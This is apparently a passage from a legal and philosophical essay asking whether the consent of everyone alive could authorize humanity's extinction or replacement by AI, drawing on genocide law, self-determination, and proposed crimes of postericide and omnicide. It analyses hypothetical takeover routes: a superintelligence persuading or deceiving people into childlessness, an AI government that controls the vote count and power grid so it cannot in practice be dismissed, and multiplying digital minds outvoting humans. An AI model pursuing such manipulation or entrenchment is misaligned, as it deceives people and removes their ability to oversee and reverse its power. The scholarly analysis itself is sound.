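Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks we can value humanity by keeping it going in a flourishing state, just as we value a great painting by preserving it rather than producing more paintings. He does not think we should create as many happy people as possible. Final value makes consent much less important, since a loss is no smaller when people agree to it, as when all the trustees of a museum agree to burn a Rembrandt.

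In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds the comparison incomplete because the Great Sphinx can survive without new sphinxes, whereas humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Valuing humanity therefore commits us to creating at least some new people, but it doesn't determine how many or who is responsible for having them.

It is also unclear whether AI successors would preserve the value that Frick describes. He locates it in capacities such as language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history. Replacing humans with machines that had all of these capacities might lose nothing of final value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include such machines. Killing every human would be an atrocity, but by that definition it might not end humanity.

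Finneron-Burns rejects that definition and argues that humanity ends if machines replace us, however capable they are. She suggests that human bodies may matter because we feel kinship with our own kind. This explains many people's horror at replacement, but it offers little protection against an agreement that everyone sincerely wants. If people came to feel more kinship with their machines than with future humans, this reason would lose its force.

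### Extinction that everyone accepts

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts these positions by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. "Further-loss views" add that something else is lost once nobody is left. Parfit gave the classic example when he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

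Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years. Equivalence theorists, who include Torres with some qualifications, would presumably have no objection. Further-loss theorists could still consider this peaceful ending a disaster. A third group, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists, think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but most of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

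The table describes a case in which every living person, including every child, has validly agreed and nobody suffers, which could not happen in practice. The last column applies each view to successors that are conscious and have good lives. In several cases, this application is an inference.

| View | If every living person agreed | If flourishing AI systems took over |
|---|---|---|
| Contractualism, as Finneron-Burns applies it | Blameless | Makes no difference |
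| Equivalence views | Not bad | Makes no difference |
| Claims of possible people (Beard and Kaczmarek) | Wrong in one respect | Might satisfy the claims of possible machines |
| Maximizing total well-being | Very bad | Could be an improvement |
| Final value of humanity (Frick) | A great loss | Depends on whether the machines count as humanity |
| Pro-extinctionism | An improvement | Depends on whether the machines suffer or do harm |

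Only contractualism and the equivalence views make the agreement itself decisive. Pro-extinctionists would welcome humanity's absence in any case, and agreement matters to most of them because it makes the process acceptable. Those who want to maximize well-being could oppose an extinction that everyone had chosen but support a replacement that many people had refused, if the successors were happy enough. Whether further-loss views would protect humanity from AI depends on which loss a particular author means.

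An outcome can also be very bad without anyone being to blame for it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". It is hard to say who would commit this crime, because each couple would have done only what any couple may do, and no couple could have saved humanity alone.

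McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, faces this problem in proposing a new international crime, "postericide", which would cover intentional or reckless conduct of a kind that could bring humanity close to extinction. She has in mind powerful people acting through states and companies. She bases the crime on the insecurity that people would suffer as humanity neared its end, not on the loss of those who would never be born. McKinnon denies that people would violate anyone's right to security if most of them freely stopped having children. If they did, people would have a duty to have children, which would conflict with one of their most basic freedoms.

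## Replacement without killing or force

The short argument against consent assumed that a peremptory norm forbids replacing humanity. That assumption is plausible for a killing programme, whatever the victims want. It is much harder to defend if people simply stop having children, or live on under machines they chose as their rulers.

### Voluntary childlessness

None of the five acts of genocide fits a population that freely chooses to have no children. Nobody kills or injures anyone, and nobody "imposes" a measure to prevent births. Extermination and enforced sterilization do not fit either. None of the eight peremptory norms on the International Law Commission's list includes a duty to reproduce.

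International law protects the choice to have no children. The 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, which 189 states have joined, gives women and men the same right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number of their children, which can be zero.

A government that used force to prevent extinction would be closer to committing a crime than the people who declined to have children. Romania banned abortion for most women in 1966 to raise its birth rate, and by common estimates about 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989. The crime against humanity of forced pregnancy is narrow, since it requires confining a woman who was made pregnant by force, but a state desperate for births might commit it.

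McKinnon discusses a case in which most people accept the teachings of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, and humanity comes close to extinction within a century. She denies that the childless would violate anyone's right to security, partly because that claim clashes with reproductive freedom. It would also imply that they violate their own right, since they would grow old in the same failing society, and few philosophers think people can owe such duties to themselves. In her view, security is closer to a public good, which people enjoy because institutions reduce threats in general, than to something each person owes to every other person.

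Humanity could also dwindle without anyone agreeing to it. South Korean women had an average of 0.75 children each in 2024, although their government had spent heavily for years to encourage births. If the whole world had that rate, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before. After ten generations, or about 300 years, there would be fewer than 6,000 births a year, compared with more than 130 million now. Such a decline seems to involve no act that a peremptory norm could forbid.

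### Pressure, payment and deception

The answer changes if someone makes people childless against their will. The Rwanda tribunal said in its 1998 judgment convicting the former mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu of genocide that measures to prevent births can be mental as well as physical, because threats or trauma can lead members of a group not to have children. A government could therefore impose such a measure without touching anyone.

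A state could also commit genocide by preventing births, without killing anyone. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London with no legal authority, concluded that China had committed genocide in Xinjiang solely by preventing births. The UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang the following year but did not call the policy genocide.

Payments are harder to classify than threats. If a government paid childless couples $5,000 a year, a prosperous couple in Oslo could ignore the offer. A couple who could not otherwise buy food might have no real choice, especially if the same government had cut their food aid the year before. A court could see the offer to them as taking advantage of a coercive environment.

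Some lawyers want the law to cover such pressure more clearly. The International Commission of Jurists is a non-governmental body of judges and lawyers. Its briefing paper *Developing the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* (2026) cites a list by the scholar Valeria Babără of conduct that can violate reproductive autonomy, including "deception or economic coercion regarding reproduction". No international court has adopted this proposal.

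In Torres's example, the superintelligent AI imposes nothing on anyone because it uses only honest arguments against having children. If it invented a study showing that babies born after 2035 would inherit a painful disease, couples who believed the study would not be making the choice they thought they were making. A prosecutor could call the lie a mental measure to prevent births, although the Rwanda tribunal mentioned only threats and trauma.

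Genocide also requires intent to destroy a group. A company whose AI companions were so engaging that its customers stopped forming families would lack that intent if it wanted only their subscriptions. An internal memo welcoming the fall in births would make a finding of intent much more likely.

A court could not question billions of couples about their motives, but it could find out what happened to those who refused. If women who had babies kept their jobs, homes and medical care, the claim of free choice would be much more believable. Official targets would make it less believable, because a government that wanted people to decide for themselves would not need a quota. Human Rights Watch cites the forced sterilization of over 300,000 women in Peru, mostly Indigenous and rural, as part of an apparent government birth control plan.

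Birth statistics would also help show whether people had chosen to have fewer children. If births in one minority fell by half in two years while its neighbours' birth rate stayed the same, a sudden change in how many children people wanted would be an unlikely explanation. A worldwide birth rate of exactly zero would be suspicious by itself, because no large population has ever chosen to stop having children.

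### Handing power to AI for good

If humans survive but AI systems govern them permanently, the norm most likely to apply is the right of self-determination. Supporters of the transfer can argue that a people exercises this right by voting for AI rule. Opponents can answer that such a vote destroys the right, because the people may never decide again.

The peremptory status of self-determination is clearest under foreign occupation. In its July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice called the right peremptory "in cases of foreign occupation". A country whose voters choose to be governed by machines is not under foreign occupation. The Commission's list includes self-determination without that limit, but applying the norm to a voluntary handover is still an inference.

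The closest rules come from the end of colonialism. Under UN General Assembly resolution 1541, adopted in 1960, a colony could achieve self-government by becoming independent, associating freely with another state, or integrating into one. Free association can leave the larger state in charge of matters such as defence, but the territory's people must remain free to change the arrangement. The Cook Islands, for instance, have been associated with New Zealand since 1965 and can end the association on their own.

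Integration can be permanent, but it must rest on "complete equality", so the new citizens have the same right as everyone else to vote and hold office. They must also have chosen integration "with full knowledge of the change in their status".

An independent state can lawfully vote to end its own existence. On 23 August 1990, East Germany's freely elected parliament voted 294 to 62 to join West Germany, and East Germany ceased to exist six weeks later. Hardly anyone thinks this violated a peremptory norm. But East Germany's people remained and took part in governing the united country. They voted in the national election that December, and Angela Merkel, who grew up in East Germany, later served as chancellor for sixteen years.

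Resolution 1541 thus allows an unequal arrangement if the people can leave it, and a permanent one if they are equals within it. A permanent transfer of power to AI would also be unequal, so it would meet neither condition.

There are two good arguments that a people could consent to AI rule. First, in 1970 the General Assembly added "any other political status freely determined by a people" to the three recognized outcomes of self-determination, which were independence, free association with another state, and integration into one. AI rule might be such a status. Second, integration shows that a people can give up some choices permanently. Hawaii's voters approved statehood in 1959, and American law gives them no way to leave the union. But Hawaiians still elect their governor and help elect the president. None of the recognized outcomes takes away both a people's choice of state and its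 say in how that state is run, and the phrase "any other political status" is weak support for allowing one that does.

The opponent therefore seems to have the better reading of self-determination. It is less certain that the peremptory part of the right extends this far. Johnston's method of subtracting whatever states accept as lawful gives no clear result, because states have neither accepted nor rejected permanent rule by AI.

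Courts have been more definite about how a people must choose. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice required a "free and genuine expression of the will" of the people concerned. In 1965, Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, then a British colony. Mauritian ministers had agreed, but they were under British authority, and in 2019 the court found that their agreement did not express the people's free and genuine will. If a government already relied on AI systems to run its police, write its budget and advise it on the law, its agreement to hand over everything else would be open to a similar objection.

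A unanimous vote would not show that consent was free. In 1969, just over a thousand delegates chosen under Indonesian control voted unanimously for West New Guinea to remain part of Indonesia, but few historians think they voted freely.

The right also belongs to each people separately, so humanity cannot exercise it as a single electorate. If every country except Fiji voted for AI rule, more than 99.9 percent of humanity might have agreed, but imposing AI rule on Fiji would still violate the Fijians' right. This is the norm's strongest application to a worldwide transfer, because it does not depend on whether a people can give up its own freedom.

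A permanent handover would probably be unlawful today in any case, because Article 25 of the Covenant gives every citizen the right to vote and to take part in public affairs. But the right to vote is not on the Commission's list of peremptory norms. If self-determination did not forbid the handover, the parties to the Covenant could consent to it by amending Article 25.

### Handovers that can be reversed only on paper

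A people that can take power back has delegated it, and international law gives states wide freedom to organize their own governments. A handover that is reversible in law but not in practice is harder to judge. For example, a constitution might let voters dismiss the AI government every ten years while the same AI system counts the votes, runs the electricity grid and supplies most of the news.

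The freedom in resolution 1541 to change an arrangement would mean little if nobody could use it, so a court would have to ask whether dismissing the system could work in practice. The case that it could would be stronger if humans could count the ballots independently and keep hospitals and water supplies running without the system. It would also be stronger if voters had previously overruled the system on something important and it had complied.

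The state would still be responsible under international law for what its new rulers did, because the conduct of any entity that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority counts as the state's own. If an AI government starved a province, other countries could demand that the state stop and make reparation. The International Criminal Court could not try the AI, because the court has jurisdiction only over human beings. It might try the officials who had handed over power, if they knew what the AI would do.

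### Losing control by granting rights

Humans could also lose power without voting to give it up. Companies might build AI systems that seem conscious and ask for freedom, wages and the vote, and many people might come to think it wrong to refuse. If a country with ten million human voters gave the vote to 100,000 digital minds, and their number doubled every year because software is easy to copy, they would outnumber the human voters in the seventh year.

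The new majority could neglect the old one without being hostile to it. A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a human to live equally well. An impartial and kind electorate could then conclude that money spent on humans would do more good elsewhere.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar scenario. After a debate about whether robots are slaves, more and more countries grant them legal rights. Robots join the workforce as legal persons, and AI politicians win elections. Humans become a small minority of voters and consumers, farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

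No peremptory norm forbids the early steps. States decide whom to admit to citizenship, and widening the vote has usually made government more legitimate. The humans in this story consented to each extension of rights. But their consent to share power did not cover losing it or starving.

Humans would gain a legal claim only late in the process, if the digital majority shut them out of politics. They could then argue that they were a people with a right to self-determination, but the government they were complaining about might already control the courts and the army.

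One way to act sooner is to restrict who can vote, as in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The Indigenous Kanak people are a minority there, and a 1998 agreement limited voting in the territory's own elections to long-term residents so that newcomers from France would not decide its future. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ten-year residence requirement. Similarly, a state could give digital minds many legal protections but reserve certain votes for humans, or humans and digital minds could govern separate territories. Such limits are hard to maintain against people who think them unjust. When France tried to widen the New Caledonian electorate in May 2024, Kanak opposition led to deadly riots.

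### Proposed crimes of postericide and omnicide

Existing norms cover these cases poorly, so some writers have proposed new ones. McKinnon's postericide would be a crime of endangerment, like drunk driving. It would cover intentional or reckless conduct of a kind that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", her term for a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had died. McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for such a crime.

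She does not discuss consent as a defence, but a court might treat it as it would in a drunk-driving case. A drunk driver cannot avoid conviction by showing that his passenger knew he was drunk and accepted the lift, because the offence protects everybody on the road. By the same reasoning, the directors of a reckless AI project could not rely on the approval of 95 percent of the public.

Whether the consent of everyone alive could authorize replacement depends on whom the crime protects. On one of McKinnon's two accounts, people who endanger humanity must answer to their contemporaries, whose unanimous agreement might be enough. On the other, they must also answer to future people, whose consent nobody can obtain.

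The definition of postericide may cover more than she intends. In her own example, people bring humanity close to extinction by voluntarily having no children, and she defends those who make that choice. But a foundation that spent billions of dollars honestly persuading people to have no children would be acting intentionally, and its campaign could bring humanity close to extinction, so a literal reading would make it guilty of postericide. To protect free choice, a drafter would have to add a requirement of force, deception or involuntary risk.

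The crime of postericide would not cover AI rule under which people live comfortably. McKinnon imagines a benign AI that reliably helps a very small human population to reproduce, and she does not count this as near extinction. She notes that a tyrannical world government could also damage human security on a global scale, but postericide would not cover that either.

Another proposal would make omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, a crime under its own convention, distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. Its supporters think this is urgent because new technologies could enable many governments and private groups to end the species on their own. Since the crime requires intent, a company that risked everyone's lives without intending to kill them would not commit omnicide, though it might commit postericide.

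The effect of consent would depend on how "destruction" is defined. Critch and Tsimerman, who are describing possible futures rather than drafting a law, use "omnicide" only for the killing of all or almost all humans and expressly exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. If a treaty adopted their definition, consent would not negate any element of the crime, just as it does not for extermination, and voluntary childlessness would be lawful.

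A wider definition could cover any deliberate ending of humanity. Couples who joined a worldwide pact to have no children would then be criminals, and their consent would be no defense because the victim would be humanity. States are unlikely to accept a crime that conflicts directly with the right to decide how many children to have.

### A duty to regulate extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the duty to protect the right to life. They conclude that governments must regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely extinction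 is.

The argument depends on the legal status of the precautionary principle, which states dispute. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law. The argument is also limited to dangerous technology, so it would not require a state to prevent voluntary childlessness, and it would apply to a transfer of power only if the transfer put lives at risk.

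Consent would have more effect here than on a peremptory norm. Two governments could agree not to hold each other to a general duty of precaution. But each would still have to protect its own population's right to life, and the other could not release it from that duty. A government violates no duty when a mountaineer risks her own life, but her willingness does not allow the government to let a company expose her neighbours to the same danger.

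### The Inter-American Court's climate opinion

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. By four votes to three, the judges recognized a new peremptory norm prohibiting human conduct that may irreversibly affect the balance of "the common ecosystem that makes life possible for species".

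The majority reasoned that states already accept some human rights protections as peremptory, that nobody can enjoy those rights without a habitable planet, and that the law must therefore forbid destroying that habitability just as strictly. In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), the legal scholar Markus Gehring explains that the judges thought the obligation would be ineffective if treaties or "mere State consent" could override it. This is the clearest judicial attempt so far to prevent states from authorizing irreversible, planetary-scale harm by agreement.

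However, the norm protects the ecosystem, not the human species in particular. A disease that killed only humans could leave the forests and oceans in better condition, and voluntary childlessness would presumably help them too. The norm would matter most if AI systems covered forests and farmland with data centres and solar panels. Whether that would be "human conduct" is debatable, but people who knowingly gave the systems the power to do it could hardly deny all responsibility.

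In that case, the consent of everyone alive should make no difference. The same opinion recognized a right to a healthy climate that, in Lexxion's summary, protects "present and future humanity, as well as Nature", and living people cannot waive a protection that also belongs to others.

The majority's reasoning could support a broader norm against ending humanity by any means, including universal childlessness. Gehring calls the preservation of human existence "the ultimate prerequisite" for protecting all other human rights, and if destroying the conditions for human rights is forbidden, ending humanity may be forbidden too. But human rights govern how states treat whatever people exist. It does not follow that there must always be people, just as a rule that every cinema must have fire exits does not require anyone to keep cinemas open.

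### Who can declare a new peremptory norm

The main objection to the Inter-American opinion is that a peremptory norm must be accepted by states, and one regional court cannot provide that acceptance. Cerqueira argues in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* that the majority confused peremptory norms with obligations *erga omnes*, which are owed to the whole international community. Every peremptory norm creates such obligations, but many of them arise from norms that are not peremptory. A few weeks after the opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that states' duties to protect the climate are *erga omnes* and did not mention peremptory status.

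The timing also raises doubts. In November 2023, in a case about pollution in the Peruvian town of La Oroya, the Inter-American Court referred only to the "progressive recognition" of such a norm. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg, one of the dissenters in 2025, found it difficult to understand how the necessary consensus could have formed in little more than a year.

Nuclear weapons provide further evidence against the norm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice acknowledged that they could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem, but it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. A very large and representative majority of states may want these weapons abolished, but the nuclear powers and their allies have not accepted a peremptory norm forbidding their use in all circumstances.

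Gehring accepts that the Inter-American Court did not follow the Commission's method, but argues that lawyers should interpret the requirement of acceptance more flexibly when human life on Earth is under threat. He also points to governments from several regions, including Vanuatu, El Salvador, Ghana and Burkina Faso, that told the International Court of Justice that climate norms were or might be peremptory. Other states denied this in the same proceedings. A handful of supporters, some of them tentative, fall far short of the majority that the Commission requires, and the seriousness of a danger is not evidence that states have agreed on a rule about it.

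A better reply is that courts can help a norm gain acceptance by naming it early. In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal called the prohibition of torture peremptory, and the International Court of Justice did the same in 2012. But states had already condemned torture in many treaties, so the tribunal was mostly describing an existing consensus. Cerqueira gives a less encouraging example, in which the Inter-American Court declared in 2006 that the duty to investigate crimes against humanity was peremptory. No other international court followed, and the Inter-American Court's own recent judgments have avoided the point.

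A norm against ending humanity would start from a weaker position than either, because states have never debated it. The support of a few scholars would not change that, but their arguments could persuade governments, whose acceptance would count toward establishing the norm.

### The convention on crimes against humanity

Governments are now negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity, in which they could accept some new limits themselves. Unlike genocide and torture, these crimes have no convention of their own. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference on such a treaty, based on articles the International Law Commission drafted in 2019. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel 2026) reports that the Assembly's legal committee discussed the conference in October 2026. A preparatory committee will meet next April, and the conference will take place in 2028 and 2029.

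States had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments for the text the conference will work on. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counts 64 documents from 62 states and other entities. Most proposals on the definition would add prohibited acts. None that Raman describes concerns AI or human extinction, but several would affect a replacement programme.

Belgium and Colombia want crimes against humanity to include "reproductive violence". The International Commission of Jurists prefers "deprivation of sexual or reproductive autonomy", which would make clear that the crime doesn't require physical violence. If states adopted that wording, a government that tricked its population into childlessness might commit a crime against humanity even if it used no force and did not intend to destroy a group. There would still be no crime if people freely consented, because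 someone who chooses not to have children is exercising her autonomy.

Mexico and Palestine want to add a crime of starvation, defined as destroying the things people need to survive or denying people access to them. Human Rights Watch supports adding a similar crime but would require that the accused's conduct be "calculated" to deny people sustenance. That requirement could exempt the indifferent AI-run governments in Critch and Tsimerman's story and the officials who served them. Neither version, as described, depends on whether the victims consented.

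The International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and environmental groups, proposes adding environmental destruction to the list of crimes against humanity. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, finds the idea admirable but doubts that it would work within a definition modelled on the Rome Statute, which requires an attack on a civilian population. That requirement would also make it difficult to prosecute people for ruining a planet if all its inhabitants had agreed to it.

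The convention's weak enforcement matters more than any of these definitions. Raman points out that it would have no court of its own and would rely on states to prosecute, so each new crime adds to the powers of a state's own prosecutors. Only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted provisions for a body to monitor governments. If a government were carrying out the replacement, its prosecutors would be unlikely to charge it, and other states could do little unless a suspect travelled abroad or the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction.

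The draft preamble recalls that the prohibition of crimes against humanity is peremptory. Acts added in 2029 would not necessarily gain that status immediately, because one treaty may have too few parties to make a norm peremptory. Tricking a population into childlessness could therefore become a crime under the convention while states that had not joined remained free, for a time, to agree among themselves to tolerate it.
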